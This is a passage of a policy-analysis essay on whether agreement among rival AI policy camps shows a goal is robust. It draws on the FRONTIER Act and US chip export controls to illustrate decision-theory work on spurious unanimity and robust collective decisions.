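Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, called the bipartisan AI bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed but concluded that, as written, it would do more harm than good. Bullock described it as a true compromise, "which means that everyone hates it". Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the bill did too little about advanced AI. Within a week, a leading House Democrat had undercut it.

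Part of the trouble was that the draft would have given safety advocates federal audits while taking protections away from other groups. A fact sheet from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) lists a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data among those the draft would override, along with part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated images, audio and video. Neither has much to do with catastrophic risk, but they matter to artists, consumers and people worried about deepfakes, who are in the position of the ethics advocates in the table.

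Supporters of pre-emption could also look for a different partner, and a package deal is fragile when one side can get what it wants elsewhere. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a rival effort by the White House and Senate Republicans that paired pre-emption with online protections for children and a law against unauthorised digital copies of people.

Bullock suggested fixing the bill with "one-to-one" pre-emption, under which a federal rule on audits, transparency or incident reporting replaces only the state rules on the same subject. Bullock expected that most safety advocates and several other opponents, including child-safety groups, would then support the bill or at least stay neutral. Obernolte and Trahan moved much closer to this approach in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July after seven weeks of revision. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*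 (2026) says the Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in those three areas, but would preserve laws that protect minors or govern how people use AI. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

The bill also gives companies a protection that the Berkeley version lacked. The Commerce Secretary's emergency order would be the federal government's only way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and the order would expire unless the Secretary renewed it. Companies had reason to value this in July, because a month earlier the administration had used export-control powers in a way that, as Bullock describes it, forced Anthropic to withdraw a model from the public altogether.

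The narrower trade won new supporters, including the digital-rights group Public Knowledge, whose backing Trahan called critical in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the override would take effect immediately while the market for outside verifiers would take years to set up, and that the three-year limit was gone. When the parties to a deal distrust each other, whichever side gets its half first has less reason to deliver the other half. Delaying the override until the federal rules are working, as one of the bill's endorsers asked, would solve much of this problem. Narrowing the override removes most of the harm to the ethics camp, but also much of what accelerationists wanted from the bargain.

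No version has become law. The FRONTIER Act had six sponsors, three from each party, and was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). That month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft with stronger regulation in exchange for pre-emption, including a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. On November 19, after the midterms, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text still to come. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so they can probably ask for more than they could have at The Curve, though Trump could still veto the result.

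### Feasibility and popularity

Political feasibility is the chance that a government will adopt a goal and keep it, if people seriously pursue it. A proposal that nobody has tried to pass has almost no chance of becoming law this year, but that alone does not make it infeasible. Feasibility comes in degrees and changes with events. For example, Trahan said the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to back a federal bill.

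Keeping a policy can be harder than adopting it. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that a framework must be able to survive "changes in Congress, administrations, and political priorities", and that only a law written by both parties could do so. This is a good reason to want a goal that opposing camps accept, but their acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass. A party with enough votes can pass a law that one camp hates, and a goal that every camp accepts can fail because no committee chair will make time for it.

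Public support for a policy goal does not mean that the organised camps agree on it. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* reports a spring 2025 survey in which Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology think tank, asked American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that slowed development, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, including large majorities of both parties, and 9 percent chose speed. The organised camps were far from agreement on that choice, and the administration in office leaned towards speed. The question was also easy to agree on because it did not mention any particular rule or who would enforce it, the details that divide the camps.

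A commentary in Fortune (2026) calls federal pre-emption of state AI laws a losing issue among voters, and more than 250 state lawmakers have opposed it. It still appears in the White House framework, both Obernolte-Trahan bills and the Senate draft, because people whose consent a federal law needs have insisted on it. Their insistence has not been enough to pass it. Jung (2026), writing for the pro-market group TechFreedom in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, thinks that overriding the states will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

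## When agreement between camps does and does not imply robustness

A goal that works in every possible world can look the same as a goal that every camp accepts, and at least one well-known definition combines the two. Kalra and colleagues define a robust decision as one that performs well "across a wide range of futures, preferences, and worldviews". A goal that fully met this definition would have both properties. In practice, people tend to show that a goal has one property and assume it has the other, which is safe only under certain conditions.

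### Agreeing on the decision first

A divided group usually starts by agreeing on assumptions about the future and then works out which option is best under them. Kalra and colleagues want the group to first test the options under everybody's assumptions, and then try to agree only on what to do.

The usual order, in which people agree on assumptions before choosing a policy, causes trouble when they can see which answer each assumption leads to. Suppose that protecting New Orleans from the strongest hurricanes would cost $20 billion. If the yearly chance of such a hurricane stays at about 1 in 500, one standard calculation values the protection at $6 billion, so the city should not build it. If climate change makes these floods five times as likely over the century, the same calculation gives $23 billion, so the city should build it. Supporters of the project therefore have a reason to argue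 for the higher probability, and opponents for the lower one. The group may never agree, or it may choose an option that works only if the forecast it settled on comes true.

The clearest argument for the reverse order is an invented case. A local government has to manage a forested valley to reduce floods and supply farmers with water, and it wants the plan with the highest net present value, which is benefits minus costs, with later years counting for less. It consults four experts. One expects the past to continue, another expects more rain and more demand for timber, a third expects less rain and more demand for timber, and the fourth expects less rain and pressure to plant trees. Any single forecast they settled on would be fairly arbitrary, so analysts score three plans in all four futures, from −4 to +4. Plan 1 is the best if the past continues, but it scores −2 if rain increases,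 when Plan 2 scores 3. Plans 2 and 3 are never more than one point behind the best plan, so all four experts could accept either one without agreeing on a forecast.

This is a strong argument, and the California water agency had some success using it with ratepayers who doubted climate change. But the four experts are a favorable case, because they all measure success by net present value and every future on the list has someone who believes in it. The camps in AI policy don't share a measure of success, and there may be futures that no camp believes in.

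In the Lake Superior study, some members of the US-Canadian board wanted to use only probabilities from climate models, while others wanted to use only the historical record. The analysis could accommodate both. The board still agreed on a recommendation, though not on a fully robust plan.

### If a goal helps in every world

Suppose for now that the camps share the same values and differ only in how likely they think each world is. They would then all give a goal the same score in any given world. Let that score, *u*(*s*), be how much better or worse the goal makes things in world *s* than leaving policy alone, and let *p*(*s*) be the probability a camp gives to that world. The camp accepts the goal if the sum of *p*(*s*) × *u*(*s*) over all worlds is above zero.

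If *u*(*s*) is positive in every world, this sum is positive whatever the probabilities are, so every camp accepts. This kind of robustness therefore implies acceptability, and the camps don't have to calculate averages. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, call the underlying principle monotonicity: someone who prefers what one option leads to in every state of the world should prefer that option. They assume it for a broad class of decision makers, including very cautious ones who judge an option by the least favourable probabilities they consider plausible.

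The goal has to beat the status quo, though, and a goal can count as scenario-robust without beating it. Policy Q in the earlier example passed with a threshold of 3 but did worse than doing nothing under slow progress. A camp that was sure of slow progress would reject Q, even if it shared everyone else's values.

Pursuing the goal must also not change which world comes about. Suppose export controls raise the score by one point whether or not there is a race with China, from 5 to 6 without one and from 2 to 3 with one. If the controls also raise the chance of a race from 20 to 80 percent, the expected score falls from 4.4 to 3.6, even though they look better in every world. We can avoid this mistake by defining worlds by facts that the policy can't alter, such as whether China would race only if provoked. In a world where China would race only if provoked, the controls lower the score from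 5 to 3, so they are no longer better in every world.

Finally, a camp may refuse an improvement because it expects to get something better by waiting. For example, AI ethics advocates may oppose a weak law because they think it will use up the political will for a strong one. They are comparing the weak law with the strong one rather than with no law.

### If every camp accepts a goal

The reverse inference fails even when the camps have identical values. For example, both camps might agree that a rule speeding up the release of new AI models would do good if progress is slow, slightly less good in a race, and enormous harm in a takeoff.

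| | Slow progress | Race | Takeoff | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the rule | +3 | +2 | −10 | |
| Camp A's probabilities | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | +2.9 |
| Camp B's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | +1.0 |

Camp A expects a value of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 from the rule, and Camp B expects 0.2 × 3 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. Both camps support the rule, Camp A because it thinks a takeoff won't happen and Camp B because it thinks the risk is worth taking. Neither has made an error of logic or overlooked the −10. If a takeoff happens, the outcome is still −10 even though both camps supported the rule.

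We can calculate how wrong the camps can be before the rule stops being worthwhile. A Californian water utility similarly asked how far off its estimates of failure could be for its pipelines to the island of Alameda while the supply stayed acceptably reliable. Whatever they think of the other two worlds, people will accept the rule if they put the chance of a takeoff below one in six, and refuse it if they put that chance above 3 in 13, or about 23 percent. Camp B's estimate is 10 percent, which could be somewhat too low without changing the camp's decision, but not too low by a factor of three.

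Agreement does extend a little beyond the camps' own beliefs. An equal mix of the two camps' probabilities is 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05, which gives the rule an expected score of 1.95, halfway between 2.9 and 1.0. Any other mix also gives a score between those two. So when camps with shared values all accept a goal, anyone whose probabilities are a weighted average of theirs should accept it too.

In *Robust Social Decisions* (2016), Danan, Gajdos and colleagues proved a general version of this result that also covers parties who give only a range of probabilities. In their example, the French government puts the chance of 4°C of global warming under some European climate policy at 10 to 50 percent, and the British government puts it at 40 to 60 percent. Suppose the European Commission wants to follow the two governments whenever they value the outcomes alike and both prefer the same policy at every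 probability in their own ranges. It can then use any probability from 10 to 60 percent. If it used 70 percent, it would sometimes overrule a preference that each government held across its whole range.

The same theorem limits what agreement can establish. If a person's probabilities are not a mixture of the camps' own, there is some choice on which all the camps agree and that person would disagree. No mixture of A's and B's probabilities gives a takeoff more than a 10 percent chance. If the right figure is 30 percent, their agreement has no bearing on whether the rule is wise.

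In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) use mixtures of the parties' beliefs to test economic policy. They call an outcome efficient or inefficient only if that verdict holds under every weighted average of those beliefs. They acknowledge that the test can miss losses caused by a mistake everybody shares, and they would let a planner with outside knowledge add beliefs that none of the parties hold.

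Shared mistakes are common enough to matter. In the 1970s, forecasters used a century of data to project American energy use up to 2000. Nearly all of them put it far too high, because they did not foresee the efficiency improvements that the 1973 oil shock would bring. A policy that suited every forecast could still have been wrong for the country's actual energy use in 2000. Climate models can also share errors, because they are built on the same knowledge and methods. They all represent the monsoons of India and West Africa imperfectly, for example, and Kalra and colleagues advise testing projects outside the models' range.

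Averaging the forecasts doesn't help with this, since an average always falls within their range. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025), which opens with experts' conflicting predictions about AI, models a planner who worries that everyone's beliefs are distorted and tries to choose policies that would hold up despite the distortion. Under fairly general conditions, this planner adopts one person's beliefs rather than any mixture, because a blend of forecasts carries less information than the forecasts that went into it. A government would find this awkward, since it would have to say whose forecast it had picked. The result also depends on a particular way of modelling the planner's worry, but it is a reason to doubt that a compromise forecast is cautious.

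### When the two tests coincide

Acceptability and robustness become the same test when every world on the list has a camp that is certain of it and all the camps share the same values. A camp that is certain of a takeoff looks only at the takeoff score, so it will refuse any goal that makes a takeoff worse. A camp that is certain of a race will do the same for a race. If no camp refuses a goal, that goal does no harm in any world. The forest example works so well because each expert believed in one future, every future had an expert, and they all wanted the same thing.

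This holds only if "robust" means no worse than the status quo. With a lower standard, such as Q's score of 3, the camps would reject some goals that meet it, and with a higher standard they would accept some goals that don't.

Few people are certain of one future, but the argument doesn't require certainty. Suppose a goal gains at most *G* in the other worlds and loses *L* in one. A camp will refuse it if the camp's probability for the bad world is above *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 3 and a loss of 10, as in the example, this threshold is 23 percent. It falls to 3 percent if the loss is 100 and rises to 75 percent if the loss is only 1. Agreement is therefore much better at screening out catastrophes than modest harms, as long as somebody with a veto gives the catastrophe a probability of at least a few percent.

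### When the camps want different things

So far the camps have disagreed only about facts, but they may also judge a policy by different goals. If a law required a year of government testing before the release of any frontier model, safety advocates would judge it by how much it reduces the risk of disaster, and accelerationists by its effect on growth and new medicines.

| | Slow progress | Race | Takeoff |
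|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates' score | +1 | +2 | +6 |
| Accelerationists' score | −3 | −4 | −2 |

The safety advocates could fairly call the law robust, because by their measure it is an improvement in every world. The accelerationists will refuse it in every world, and no forecast can change their minds, because any weighted average of their scores (−3, −4 and −2) is negative. They could accept all the safety advocates' evidence that a takeoff is near and still vote no. Only a different law, or a concession on something else, would win them over.

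Taken literally, the definition that combines futures with preferences and worldviews requires a good score in every cell of such a table. A goal with those scores would be robust by each camp's own measure and acceptable to all of them. But the definition doesn't help with a goal that scores well across one row and badly across the other, and many contested goals in AI policy are probably like that.

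Agreement between camps also establishes less when they differ in values as well as beliefs, because the differences can cancel out and produce agreement for contradictory reasons. In the climate example, the Commission could use any probability from 10 to 60 percent because the French and British valued the outcomes alike. Danan and colleagues show that if the two governments want different things, the Commission can respect all their firm agreements only by using probabilities that both find plausible, between 40 and 50 percent. If the French range were 10 to 30 percent, no probability would be plausible to both, and the Commission could follow every agreement only by giving one government's interests no weight.

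Silence is even harder to interpret, since some camps let a goal pass only because they cannot tell whether it would help. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) study groups in which people withhold judgment because their beliefs are too imprecise to settle the question. They find that a society that treats this silence as consent will in most cases end up following one person's values. Their model is abstract, but it suggests that a lack of objections should count for less than explicit agreement.

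One way to tell whether a dispute is about facts or values is to ask each camp what it would want if it knew the other camp's world was coming. If a camp's answer changes, at least part of the dispute is factual. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (Lempert and Turner, 2020) describes a similar tool. Analysts first work out a preferred strategy for each worldview, then use a "utopia-dystopia matrix" to compare each strategy from the standpoint of the other worldviews. Unlike the method in the 2014 paper with the forest example, which Lempert also co-wrote, this one does not rely on everyone using one scorecard.

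Linnerooth-Bayer (2021), in *On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues*, compares this method with a three-year attempt to reduce landslide risk in a small Italian town. The organisers interviewed 43 people and found three competing views of the problem. Some blamed overdevelopment of the mountain and wanted parks and organic gardens. Others blamed heavier rain and wanted concrete barriers and holding ponds. The rest thought the main problem was a shortage of money, and were open to moving the few homes at highest risk. Each group designed its own plan with technical experts, and then the groups negotiated a combined plan. Linnerooth-Bayer favours this approach because people who change their minds during a consultation usually change them back when they return to their own organisations.

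The Italian groups reached a compromise without changing one another's minds, which is good evidence that people can agree on a decision while still disagreeing about the problem. Their agreement is not evidence that the combined plan would hold back a severe landslide, because that depends on the mountain and the barriers rather than on who supports the plan.

### Counting worlds instead of camps

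When camps share values, the number of camps behind a goal matters much less than the range of worlds they take seriously. Suppose Camp C, whose probabilities are exactly halfway between those of A and B, joins them in supporting the fast-release rule. C was certain to agree once A and B did, so its support adds no evidence that the rule is robust. Fifty more camps like it would make the rule easier to pass and no safer. But a single Camp D with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would expect −1.2 and refuse to support it.

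For the same reason, party labels are a poor guide to robustness across possible worlds. The FRONTIER Act's six sponsors are evenly split between the parties, which is some evidence about its chances in Congress. But if all six expect roughly the same future, the split is very little evidence about how the bill would perform in a different one.

The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams are a much better pair for this purpose, because their forecasts are decades apart. Their joint support for disclosure covers a wider range of futures than the support of a dozen groups that all expect AGI in the early 2030s. Even so, their agreement doesn't guarantee robustness across possible worlds. Someone whose median date for strong AGI is 2030 still gives even odds to a later date, and could support a measure that does slightly badly if AGI comes early and much better if it comes late. The teams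 may well be right that such measures make sense in any future, but showing this requires an argument about each future as well as their agreement.

There may be possible worlds that no camp focuses on. None of the four main camps seems to think much about a future in which the AI investment boom collapses and a leading developer goes bankrupt while thousands of businesses still depend on its models. All four camps could support a law that places every duty to test, disclose and report on the developer, but in that future the law could leave nobody to carry out those duties.

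## Agreement for incompatible reasons

Two camps that disagree about both facts and values can still support the same policy, because one disagreement can cancel out the other. Philippe Mongin calls this spurious unanimity in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). The Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, anyone judging on society's behalf should prefer it too. Mongin thinks the principle is wrong when people's reasons conflict.

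### The bridge

In Mongin's example, L is a poor country with old traditions of craft and farming. T, across the river, has modernised quickly and damaged its own traditions and environment. An international organisation is eager to build a bridge between them as soon as the people of L agree. One group in L considers the old way of life backward and expects the bridge to bring a flood of products, people and techniques that will sweep it away. The other group loves the old way of life and thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, so it expects the bridge to make life a little more convenient and change nothing else. Both groups want the bridge, but Mongin argues that the organisation should give their agreement no weight.

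Neither group is being irrational, since each has a coherent forecast and draws the right conclusion from it. The argument rests on three premises:

1. Anyone who judges on society's behalf that the bridge is better needs a reason for thinking so.
2. The bare fact that people prefer the bridge is not a reason. They may not have considered, for instance, how it will redirect trade.
3. The judge may use only people's preferences and their reasons for them, and may not add any others.

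The judge's reasons therefore have to come from the reasons people already have. If everyone in L wanted the bridge because it would bring convenience without harm, the judge could adopt that reason. But one group wants it because they expect the old life to end, the other because they expect it to survive, and the judge has no permitted way to choose between these reasons. Mongin concludes only that the agreement does not settle whether to build the bridge.

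The third premise is unrealistic for a government, which can study what happened to other small countries and make its own forecast. But the government would then be relying on its study rather than on the agreement, so Mongin's point would stand. The second premise is easier to dispute, because many people think that in a democracy the citizens' agreement is itself a reason to act.

Mongin shows that, in the standard theory of rational choice, if two people's probabilities differ and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for opposite reasons. We cannot infer from this how often such options come up for a vote.

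### An illustration with chip export controls

Suppose that controls on chip sales to China would increase the American lead in AI, and that the United States could use the extra time either for caution or for speed. Safety advocates want it used for caution and think there is a 70 percent chance that it will be. Hawks want it used for speed and think there is a 70 percent chance of that. Each camp scores its preferred use at 10, the other use at 0 and the status quo at 5, and the controls cost each camp 1. These numbers are only an illustration. After the cost, the scores are:

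| | Controls, lead used for caution | Controls, lead used for speed | No controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety advocates | 9 | −1 | 5 |
| Hawks | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| Sum | 8 | 8 | 10 |

Both camps support the controls because each expects a score of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × (−1) = 6 with them, compared with 5 without them. Yet the two camps' scores add up to 8 however the country uses its lead, compared with 10 if it imposes no controls. The controls take one point from each camp. Without that loss, they would amount to a bet in which one camp wins five points and the other loses five. Each camp accepts the loss because it expects to win the bet.

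This calculation adds the camps' scores, which assumes that a point for the hawks is worth as much as a point for the safety advocates. The weights don't have to be exactly equal, because the controls do worse than the status quo in both worlds as long as the safety advocates' scores get between 40 and 60 percent of the total weight. If their scores counted twice as much as the hawks', the controls would be worthwhile in the world where the lead goes to caution.

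### How the camps have defended the controls

Some safety advocates have given the reason attributed to them in the illustration. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei imagined a two-year American lead and suggested spending perhaps six months of it on the safety of America's own systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants developers to slow down and "make wise use of the time we gain".

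But people at Anthropic also give hawkish reasons. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, complained that the Biden administration had not acted fast enough to "maintain and extend America's lead in AI". Senators tend to respond to that kind of argument, so the testimony is weak evidence of the company's main motive. Even so, Amodei said in the ChinaTalk interview that he doubted China would use powerful AI well.

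The hawks are also a mixed group. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the original October 2022 controls as half of a strategy whose other half was to help American companies pursue AGI. That fits hawks who want to use the lead to move faster. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because the country would lose its edge over China. But Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, puts Anthropic and many technology hawks on the same side, and describes these hawks as giving up Chinese revenue and some of their own speed in exchange for controls and guardrails.

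So the camps seem to share at least one reason, which is that they would rather the United States led than China. In Qi's article for the state newspaper Global Times, Chinese experts similarly said that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop both aim to contain China. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that reading, but the reading is at least partly right.

The result changes if the camps share a reason for supporting the controls. Suppose both see some value in an American lead even when it is badly used, so each scores its less favoured use at 4 instead of 0. After subtracting the cost, the scores are 9 and 3, which sum to 12 in either world, compared with 10 for doing nothing. The controls score higher than doing nothing if each camp scores its less favoured use above 2. Nobody has measured these scores, but the camps' public statements suggest that they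 are above 2, and that the real agreement is much less spurious than the one in the illustration.

Other supporters' reasons are harder to classify. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks an aggressively adversarial attitude to China makes good outcomes less likely. In *Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, Wilkins (2026) finds opposition to the sales among both conservative hawks and progressives, and complains that lawmakers usually explain it only as a matter of "national security". That phrase is compatible with either use of the lead, so an outsider can hardly tell from it whether two lawmakers' reasons conflict.

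The camps may also share a mistake about whether the controls work. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that the controls only help the Chinese government's push for self-sufficiency in chips. Rhodium Group estimates that with strict controls the United States would have 17 times China's computing power in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, and 5 times if it grows quickly. With looser controls the figures are 5 and 3. Strict controls therefore give the United States a larger lead at either rate of growth. But if strict controls cause the quick growth, they should be compared with looser controls and slow growth. The United States would have 5 times China's computing power in both cases, so strict controls would gain it nothing by 2030.

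### Which agreements should count

Mongin considers counting unanimous preferences only when people agree about both which outcomes are more likely and which are better. He rejects even this, because people who share a forecast may each hold evidence that, when combined, would refute it.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a milder repair. They compare two trades. In one, Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, so they swap fruit. In the other, Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, Bill thinks the chance is one-third, and they bet a dollar each. The trades are mathematically identical, and everyone involved is glad to make them, but Ann and Bill are betting because they hold beliefs that cannot both be right, whereas Alice and Bob differ only in their tastes, which cannot be wrong.

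Gilboa and colleagues object to only some deals between people with different beliefs. Suppose a computer scientist thinks her start-up has a 90 percent chance of success but cannot bear the risk of paying for it herself. An investor who puts the chance at 30 percent might still fund it for half the profit. This deal does not depend on their disagreement, since both would still want it if they agreed that the chance was 90 percent.

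The no-betting condition separates the start-up from the oil bet. Everyone affected by a policy must prefer it given their own beliefs, and there must also be some single belief, which nobody has to hold, under which they would all prefer it. In the illustration, safety advocates gain from export controls only if the chance that the lead is used for caution is above 0.6, and hawks gain only if it is below 0.4. No probability meets both requirements, so the controls fail the condition. With the milder scores, where each camp gives its less favoured use a 4, safety advocates need a probability above one-third and hawks need one below two-thirds. Both would gain if they believed the probability was 0.5, so the controls pass.

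Unlike the sums in the table, this test does not require comparing one camp's points with another's. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a shared belief exists exactly when, for every weighting of the parties, the weighted total improves in at least one world. Export controls fail in the original illustration because the total falls in both worlds when the parties have equal weights.

The condition is also convenient in politics because an analyst can check for a shared belief using only the camps' scores for each outcome, without knowing what they really believe, although camps can misstate their scores too. Its weakness is that the shared belief can be far-fetched. The fast-release rule from the previous section passes easily because both camps would expect to gain if they were certain that no takeoff was coming, even though the rule would do enormous harm in a takeoff.

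Danan and colleagues discuss a stricter version in which each party must still gain when it adopts any other party's beliefs. The milder export controls fail this test. If safety advocates accepted the hawks' 30 percent chance of caution, they would expect 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.8, just below the status quo.

Danan and colleagues' rule counts an agreement only if each party prefers the policy at every probability in its range. If the ranges overlap, all parties prefer the policy at any probability they share, so it automatically passes the no-betting condition and can't be a pure bet. Suppose that in the original illustration both camps thought the chance of caution could be anything from 30 to 70 percent. Each would expect to lose at the unfavourable end, so neither would firmly support the controls. If the ranges don't overlap, a government following Danan and colleagues could disregard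 the camps' agreement on export controls, because the camps want opposite things from the controls.

The test by Brunnermeier and colleagues, which considers every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, goes further and rejects the controls if the government adds up the scores. The sum is 8 in both worlds, so the expected sum is 8 whatever the probabilities are. The test does not always give a definite verdict because, as Mudekereza points out, it leaves some policies unranked.

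Even identical beliefs do not solve the problem if we also count people's reluctance to judge. In a December 2025 example by Kurata and Nakamura, two politicians, Ann and Bob, both think the probability of state A could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. A reform would give Ann 30 points in state A and −70 in state B, and the reverse for Bob. The status quo gives each of them 0. Ann expects to gain 10 from the reform if the probability of state A is 80 percent, and Bob expects the same gain if it is 20 percent, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good.

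Society should still say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, even though neither Ann nor Bob would, because the reform lowers their combined score by 40 in both states. Ann and Bob reach the same position by relying on opposite ends of a range they share, so their unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs are the same. The ordinary Pareto principle is unaffected because neither of them firmly prefers the reform, but the problem arises when a government treats a lack of objection as consent. For example, if the safety advocates and hawks shared a range of 20 to 80 percent, neither would say that the status quo was at least as good as export controls, though neither would endorse the controls.

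There is also a risk of discounting too many agreements. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting condition may be too narrow for people who do not have exact probabilities. Many people in AI policy do not, so an agreement that fails the condition should be examined more closely rather than dismissed.

### The case for mixed motives

Coalitions with mixed motives pass good laws all the time, and Sunstein's defence of agreement without shared reasons depends partly on this. Mongin's argument is hard to reconcile with such coalitions, as a second version of the bridge example shows. Everyone now knows that the bridge will both end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the traditions gone but would prefer that the poor not become more comfortable, because more comfort would lead the poor to demand more say in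 politics. "Sentimentalists" want the poor to be more comfortable but regret the loss of the traditions. Each group thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it doesn't, so both support the bridge. Mongin still thinks their agreement should carry no weight.

This is hard to accept, because nobody has made a mistake and both groups will get exactly what they expected. Gilboa and colleagues do not object to the Pareto principle when there is no uncertainty, and their view seems better. If we discounted every agreement in which people dislike each other's reasons, we would have to discount most political compromises. Mongin's objection is much stronger when people agree only because of forecasts that cannot all be true.

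What citizens agree on may also deserve respect, whatever their reasons. If everyone in L votes for the bridge, a foreign organisation that refuses to build it because their reasons conflict is overruling them about their own country. Mongin replies that deciding is different from preferring. A candidate might win every vote even though some voters preferred a rival and voted tactically, and the result would still be legitimate. Mongin admits that spurious unanimity probably creates a problem for democratic sovereignty, but not one serious enough to call that sovereignty into question. On this view, Congress is entitled to pass export controls that both camps support for opposite reasons, and an official could not cite Mongin to justify refusing to enforce them. But the vote would not show whether the controls will do any good.

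Respect for people's choices is also a weaker argument when those choices put others at risk. Ann and Bill each risk a dollar of their own on the oil price, but two camps that bet on export controls are also betting on behalf of chip workers, foreign customers and everyone who would suffer in an AI disaster, most of whom have no part in the agreement. The camps' agreement would deserve more deference if each knew that the other was counting on the opposite result and still wanted to go ahead.

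### When the facts arrive

New evidence usually helps people agree, but it can only break up a coalition like the one in the original illustration. Suppose both camps come to agree on the probability that the lead will be used for caution. If it is above 60 percent, the hawks stop supporting the controls. If it is below 40 percent, the safety advocates stop supporting them. If it is in between, both camps stop. The coalition therefore lasts only while its members disagree about how the lead will be used, which gives them a reason not to press each other on the subject.

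Sometimes only one side's support depends on its forecast. In an example from the 2014 paper by Danan and colleagues, a country considers an expensive device to protect its fish from predators that will arrive if the sea warms by 3 degrees. The fishing industry expects at least 4 degrees and wants the device. The technology industry expects only 2 degrees but wants the device because it would build it. If the fishing industry accepted the technology industry's forecast, it would stop supporting the device, while the technology industry would want it whatever the temperature.

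Support can also disappear without any change in forecasts. In another version, the fishermen are cautious and want the device as insurance. They would lose interest if a treaty let them fish in a neighbour's safe waters.

Events in late 2026 were a partial test of the American coalition. In September, Amodei openly proposed slowing down, so hawks should have known that at least some of their allies wanted to use the lead for caution. Export controls still got tighter. Rhodium Group describes a November rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, that stopped Chinese developers from renting American computing power in overseas data centres. If hawks had cared only about speed, their support for the controls might have weakened, so the tightening is some evidence that they value the lead itself, however the country uses it.

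The evidence is limited because there was also a scandal that month over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese agent. MacCarthy thinks the scandal allowed a bipartisan consensus for tighter controls to return, although it had no logical bearing on the case for relaxing them. The hawks may also have expected to win the argument over speed, since no law requires American companies to slow down.

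A deal with China would test the coalition more severely. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. Using restrictions as a bargaining chip requires a willingness to lift them, which a hawk who wants a permanent lead need not share. Safety advocates could also disagree among themselves, since Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

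If the United States uses its lead for speed, the safety advocates in the original illustration will score −1 and want to repeal the controls, while the hawks will score 9 and want to keep them. The safety advocates may not have the votes for repeal, and lifting the controls would not give back the time already spent. They would have done better to settle how the lead would be used before supporting the law.

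A law could reduce the gamble by reserving part of the lead for safety work, much as Amodei suggested spending six months out of two years. Suppose each camp scored such a split at 7, or 6 after the cost. Both would get that 6 for certain, and neither would be relying on the other's forecast being wrong. A score of 7 is plausible if each camp cares most about the first few months it gets. Writing the split into law would be very difficult, because nobody can measure a lead to the nearest month and a later Congress could change the split. Before the vote, the camps would also have to argue about how to use the lead, and they might not agree on any law.

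## Whether consensus is evidence that a goal is sound

Agreement between rival camps may be evidence that a goal is sound, but it does not prove that the goal works in every possible world. The agreement sometimes rests on forecasts that cannot all be true. An outsider who knows only that four rival groups endorse a policy might reasonably think better of it, but how much better depends on how the groups came to endorse it.

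### Four endorsements

In this section, a goal is sound if adopting it would do more good than harm. As an illustration, suppose that 30 percent of proposed goals are sound, and that each of four camps endorses a sound goal with probability 0.8 and an unsound one with probability 0.5.

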